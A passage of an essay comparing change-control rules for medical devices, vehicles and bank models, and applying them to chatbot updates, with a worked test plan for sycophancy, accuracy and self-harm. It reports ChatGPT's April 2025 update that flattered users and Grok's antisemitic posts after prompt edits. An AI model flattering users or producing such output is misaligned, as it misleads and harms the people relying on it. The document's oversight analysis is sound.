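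Suppose the maker retrains such a device on more heart scans. If its plan covers retraining, the new version must pass every test in the protocol before the maker can release it under the plan. If the maker wants the software to guide scans of another organ, it will almost certainly need a new application, because that changes what the device is for.

The FDA publishes a summary of a device's authorisation but not the company's full application, so outsiders may learn that a plan exists without seeing the detailed protocol. Device makers that use a plan also have labelling duties, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

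### Vehicles

Carmakers can change a vehicle's software over the air. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) regulates these updates through *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates.

A manufacturer must first show that it has a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. A government approval authority assesses the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that this audit-based approach is very different from conventional vehicle regulation.

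For each update, the manufacturer must work out and record whether it will affect any system that needed official approval, such as the brakes. The manufacturer must also check whether the update adds or alters a function, or affects anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely. If the update affects the vehicle's technical performance or its approval documents, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which can accept the change under the existing approval or require another test report.

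The manufacturer can release other updates without notifying the authority. But UNECE requires the authority to check periodically that the manufacturer is deciding properly which updates to report, particularly when it chose not to report one. The authority can do this by sampling, and it can withdraw the vehicle's approval if the manufacturer breaks the rules. This is a sensible way to handle frequent updates, because it gives a company a reason to classify changes honestly even when nobody reviews each one in advance.

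The manufacturer must also keep a record of every update's purpose, the functions it may affect, the configuration of approved systems before and after it, and confirmation that it passed its tests. Documents from the original approval must remain available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

Some vehicles have an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of the UN regulation that the software must satisfy. An inspector can read it through the vehicle's standard diagnostic port. Each identifier has a register of software versions, with hashes or similar data for detecting altered files. The manufacturer must be able to check that the software on an approved component matches the register.

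However, a minor software update can leave the RXSWIN unchanged, because the manufacturer has to change it only when an update leads to a new or extended approval. The UN's vehicle forum has adopted amendments to the identifier rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), a page on a site that follows vehicle regulation, describes them at the proposal stage.

Before an update runs, the manufacturer must be able to tell the vehicle's user why it is making the update and how the vehicle's functions will change. Afterwards, it must be able to tell the user whether the update worked and what changed. The regulation doesn't give owners a right to refuse an update or return to the old version because they prefer it.

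The system also has gaps. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in March 2026 Germany described a case in which one country's authority had certified a manufacturer's management system and another country's had approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. Germany proposed that a single authority do both jobs. The UK replied that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that work with several authorities. Anyone designing similar rules for chatbots would also face the question of whether to require a single authority, because providers release chatbots in many countries at once.

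### Banks

For 15 years, the main US guidance on bank models was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance is looser. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for not following it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 text had no such threshold, according to a comparison by the consultancy Management Solutions (2026).

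Under the guidance, how closely a bank controls a model depends on its materiality, which combines how much the bank relies on the model's results with what it uses them for. A model that affects a large portfolio, or helps the bank meet a legal requirement, deserves more scrutiny than one with little influence on decisions. If a model is immaterial, the bank may do little more than list it and watch for signs that it has become material.

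A bank keeps an inventory of its models with enough information to understand their risks. It generally has each model validated before first use, which means checking the design, the data and how well the results match what happened. It then monitors the model. How often it repeats the validation depends partly on how often and how extensively the model changes.

The people who challenge a model need enough expertise, independence and influence to get it changed. They can work for the bank, and the regulators now put more weight on the quality of a review than on the reviewers' place in the organisation. Under the guidance, banks should keep adequate documentation, which can help them track recommendations, responses and exceptions. Unlike the vehicle rules, the guidance doesn't prescribe an entry for each change.

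The regulators excluded generative AI and agentic AI from the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". They still expect banks to choose suitable controls for such systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, adds that the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI. So a bank can borrow ideas from this guidance for a customer chatbot, but the guidance doesn't provide official instructions for managing one.

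### Five shared elements, and one chatbot update

The three systems differ greatly in legal force, but they have five elements in common.

| Element | Medical devices (US) | Vehicles (UN Regulation 156) | Banks (US guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification by risk | Could the change significantly affect safety or effectiveness? | Does it affect an approved system or safe operation? | How material is the model? |
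| Tests fixed in advance | In the change control plan | In the manufacturer's audited procedures and the rules for each system | In performance thresholds set by the bank |
| Identifier | Unique device identifier | RXSWIN or software version | Entry in the model inventory |
| Retained records | Quality-system records | A record of every update | Documentation suited to the model's risk |
| Outsider with access | The FDA | The approval authority or its testing service | Bank supervisors, as well as independent reviewers |

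On 22 January 2026, OpenAI edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model "more conversational". If OpenAI classified updates by what could go wrong and how many people they would affect, it would have to treat this one as at least moderately risky, even if it changed only a sentence. The update that made ChatGPT flatter users in April 2025 also changed its manner, and OpenAI had expected that change to be subtle.

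Before seeing any results, OpenAI would next write down how much more conversational the model should become and what must stay the same, because people tend to find reasons to release something they have already built. In April 2025, a written rule to resolve testers' doubts before release would have made it harder for OpenAI to give its user trial more weight than its expert testers' doubts.

The update would also need an identifier, because ChatGPT's users saw the name GPT-5.2 Instant both before and after the edit. OpenAI could show a short configuration code beside each answer and change it whenever it changed the weights, core prompt, tool descriptions or classifiers. The rule for changing the code should be stricter than the RXSWIN's, since a code that stayed the same after minor edits would not have changed for this one. Each answer needs its own code, rather than one for the whole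 app, because a router can send two messages in the same chat to different models.

A user who got a strange reply could then quote the code in a complaint. OpenAI would look it up and find the exact prompt, the test results and the name of the person who approved the change. The code wouldn't reveal any of this to the public. An outside reviewer could check that OpenAI hadn't changed the stored text later by comparing its hash with the one the company had published at the time.

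### A change plan for a warmer style

The plan below adapts the FDA's three parts to a chatbot with about a million conversations a day. The numbers are illustrative, and a real company should agree on them with an outside reviewer before running the tests.

**Permitted changes.** For the next 12 months, the provider may edit the core system prompt or retrain the model to make greetings, acknowledgements and tone warmer. It may not use this plan to change what the model refuses, how it advises on health, law or money, or how it uses memory. It may not make the model act as a romantic partner or encourage users to keep talking. If the provider combines changes, it must test them together.

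The provider runs the five tests on the exact version it plans to release, with memory both on and off. The version must pass all of them.

| Test | Questions or conversations per version | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1,000 | Raters who don't know which version is which find the new answer warmer in 55% to 70% of pairs |
| Agreement with false claims or harmful plans | 1,500 | The provider can be 95% confident that the rate has risen by less than 2 percentage points |
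| Accuracy on health, law and money | 1,500 | The provider can be 95% confident that accuracy has fallen by less than 3 percentage points |
| Delusions and self-harm | 3,000 | No answer endorses a delusion or encourages self-harm |
| Users who want to leave | 500 | No answer asks the user to stay |

The new version goes to 1% of users for three days, to 10% for four more, and then to everyone except a small comparison group that keeps the old version for another two weeks. Each day, reviewers check 10,000 random conversations from each version for flattery and other listed faults. If the new version has more than 1.5 times as many faults as the old one, the provider restores the complete old configuration within 24 hours, even if users rate the new version highly. The provider keeps the old configuration ready to run for 90 days.

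**Impact assessment.** Some users find the current version cold, and a warmer one may make it easier for them to ask for help. It may also flatter people, agree with their mistakes or encourage them to rely on it too much. Stored memories could make these problems worse. The tests and daily checks cover these risks, but the tests use short conversations and may miss effects that build up over months.

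**Records and notice.** The provider publishes a release note when the first users receive the update. It gives an outside reviewer both versions of the prompt, all the test results and any concerns testers raised. It keeps these records for at least three years.

The warmth test has an upper limit because the reviewer would have approved only a modest change. If raters preferred the new version's tone in 95% of pairs, the provider would have made a much bigger change than it described, and should ask for a separate review.

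The agreement test puts the burden of proof on the provider, so running a small test makes passing harder. Under the more familiar rule, an update passes if the test finds no significant difference between the versions, which rewards a company for running a test too small to detect one.

Suppose the old version agrees with 75 of the 1,500 false claims or harmful plans, or 5%, and the new version agrees with 84, or 5.6%. The observed increase is 0.6 percentage points. The margin for chance is:

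1.645 × √[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.056 × 0.944) ÷ 1,500] = 0.0135, or 1.35 percentage points

Adding the two numbers gives 1.95 points, so the update just passes. Using 1.645 gives 95% confidence that the true increase is no higher than this total. With one more bad answer, the update would fail. With only 100 conversations per version, the margin alone would be about five points, and the update would fail even if both versions scored the same.

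Some harmless updates will fail a test this strict. With 1,500 conversations per version, an update that has no effect on agreement would pass about four times out of five. The provider could improve those odds by running a larger test, but it shouldn't repeat the same test until the update passes.

The test for delusions and self-harm also has limits. If 3,000 test conversations produce no bad answers, the provider can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000 for conversations like those. With a million real conversations a day, even a much lower rate could produce harmful answers daily. The rollback condition therefore uses a rate, because if a single bad answer triggered a rollback, the provider would probably have to withdraw every version, including the old one.

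Chance alone would rarely trigger the daily check. If reviewers normally find faults in 1% of conversations, they would expect about 100 faulty conversations in each sample of 10,000. If the two versions were equally good, the new one's sample would contain more than one and a half times as many faults as the old one's on about one day in 500.

A plan that covers a whole year could also let small changes add up. If the provider compares each update only with the one before, five updates could each raise the rate of agreement by one point and all pass, leaving the chatbot five points worse at the end of the year. The provider should therefore compare every update with the version in use when the reviewer approved the plan.

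OpenAI never published how often its April 2025 update agreed with false claims, so no one can say for certain whether the update would have passed. It would very probably have failed, given how obvious the flattery was to users.

### A product with no single purpose

The FDA's approach depends on a device's intended use. Caption Guidance helps people take images of the heart, so testers know which images to collect and what a good result looks like. A chatbot may write a wedding speech, explain a tax form or talk to someone in crisis, and no list of tests can cover everything people ask it to do.

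The vehicle rules offer a partial answer. A car can be used for many different journeys, and regulators approve the systems that matter on all of them, such as steering and brakes. A chatbot's regulator could similarly focus on behaviours that matter in many kinds of conversation, including agreement with false claims and responses to self-harm. The plan for a warmer style takes this approach and doesn't cover individual tasks such as writing wedding speeches.

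But engineers know what brakes are for and how they fail, whereas the next serious fault in a chatbot may be one that nobody has listed. A model trained to be warmer might also become worse at keeping secrets in a role-playing game, and this plan wouldn't detect that. The bank regulators warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and unexpected uses are normal for chatbots. So I expect pre-release tests to catch repeats of known failures much more reliably than new ones, and live monitoring and rollback would have to deal with the rest.

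The bank guidance excludes generative AI, so the officials who know these rules best have chosen not to apply them to chatbots yet. They gave as their reason that the technology is new and changing quickly, and did not claim that inventories or independent reviews would be useless for it. Still, the exclusion is a reason to try such rules on a few chatbots before making them compulsory.

### Updates several times a week

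xAI edited the prompt of Grok's reply bot three times in a week in July 2025. If a regulator had to approve every edit, companies would either stop making small improvements or save them up for large releases, which are harder to test and to investigate.

The FDA can approve a range of changes once, carmakers can release many updates without notifying the approval authority, and banks set their own schedules for validation. Similarly, a chatbot provider with an approved plan for style changes could make three edits in a week, as long as each passed the tests. Edits outside any plan, such as xAI's instruction about politically incorrect claims, would need a separate review. This seems appropriate, since that instruction deserved more thought than a change to Grok's greeting.

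Companies would still find the tests a nuisance for very small edits. They could run a shorter set of tests for corrections such as a misspelt product name, and let the outside reviewer check a sample of those decisions, as vehicle authorities do. The reviewer should be fairly strict about what counts as small, since Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code also looked harmless at first.

### Urgent fixes

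A rule that slows bad changes can also slow repairs. OpenAI made its first repair to the flattering version of ChatGPT on a Sunday night, by editing the system prompt. If it had needed permission from an office that opened on Monday morning, users would have received more bad advice in the meantime.

The FDA usually lets a company make a pure cybersecurity fix, or return a device to its cleared specification, without a new application. Bank regulators accept that a bank may have an urgent reason to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, they suggest that the bank tell the people affected about the model's limitations, and either restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely.

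Vehicles must be able to return to the previous software version, or enter a safe state, if an update fails or stops partway. This requirement doesn't cover an update that installs properly and then makes the car behave badly. A chatbot needs rollback for bad behavior much more often than for a failed installation, because a harmful update usually installs without trouble.

An emergency route for chatbots could let the provider restore a complete earlier configuration at any time, without permission. It could also allow new restrictions or corrective instructions for up to two weeks while the provider tests them. The provider would tell the outside reviewer within a day and publish a short notice. Without the time limit, a company could label an ordinary update urgent and never test it. The banks' exception for "an urgent business need" would be too broad, since a competitor's launch might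 qualify.

Restoring an old prompt or old weights isn't always safe either. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on restored instructions, which were running with newer software and perhaps a different model. The plan above therefore requires the provider to restore the whole earlier configuration.

### The cost for small companies

Running the five tests would be cheap for a large provider. They involve 7,500 questions or conversations per version, or 15,000 for two. At the API prices and message lengths assumed earlier for a developer's upgrade, that would cost about $400, and somewhat more if the conversations are long. Marking the answers would cost much more, because a person spending two minutes on each of the 15,000 would need 500 hours. The daily checks would add 20,000 conversations a day, so any company would need software to do most of the marking, with people checking a sample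 and the serious cases.

OpenAI could handle this easily, but a company with five employees probably couldn't. It might stop improving its app or switch to a larger company's product. The bank regulators address a similar problem by aiming their guidance at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and letting all banks match their controls to the risk. A chatbot rule could likewise exempt products with few users, or allow them smaller tests with wider margins and a slower release.

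Size alone would be a poor test, though, because a companion app with 50,000 lonely teenagers may need more care than an office tool with a million users. The bank guidance can also apply to a smaller bank whose models expose it to significant risk. A chatbot regulator could similarly apply its rules to small products that deal with children, health or emotional support.

Small companies could also share the work of testing. Most of them build on another company's model, so the provider could run the general tests once and give its customers the results. The customers would still have to test their own prompts and tools. Similarly, when a bank buys a model from a vendor that keeps its code and data secret, regulators expect the bank to learn what it can about the model's design and performance, and to monitor the results itself. A small tutoring app might test its chatbot on a few hundred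 questions from real lessons each time it changes its prompt or model.
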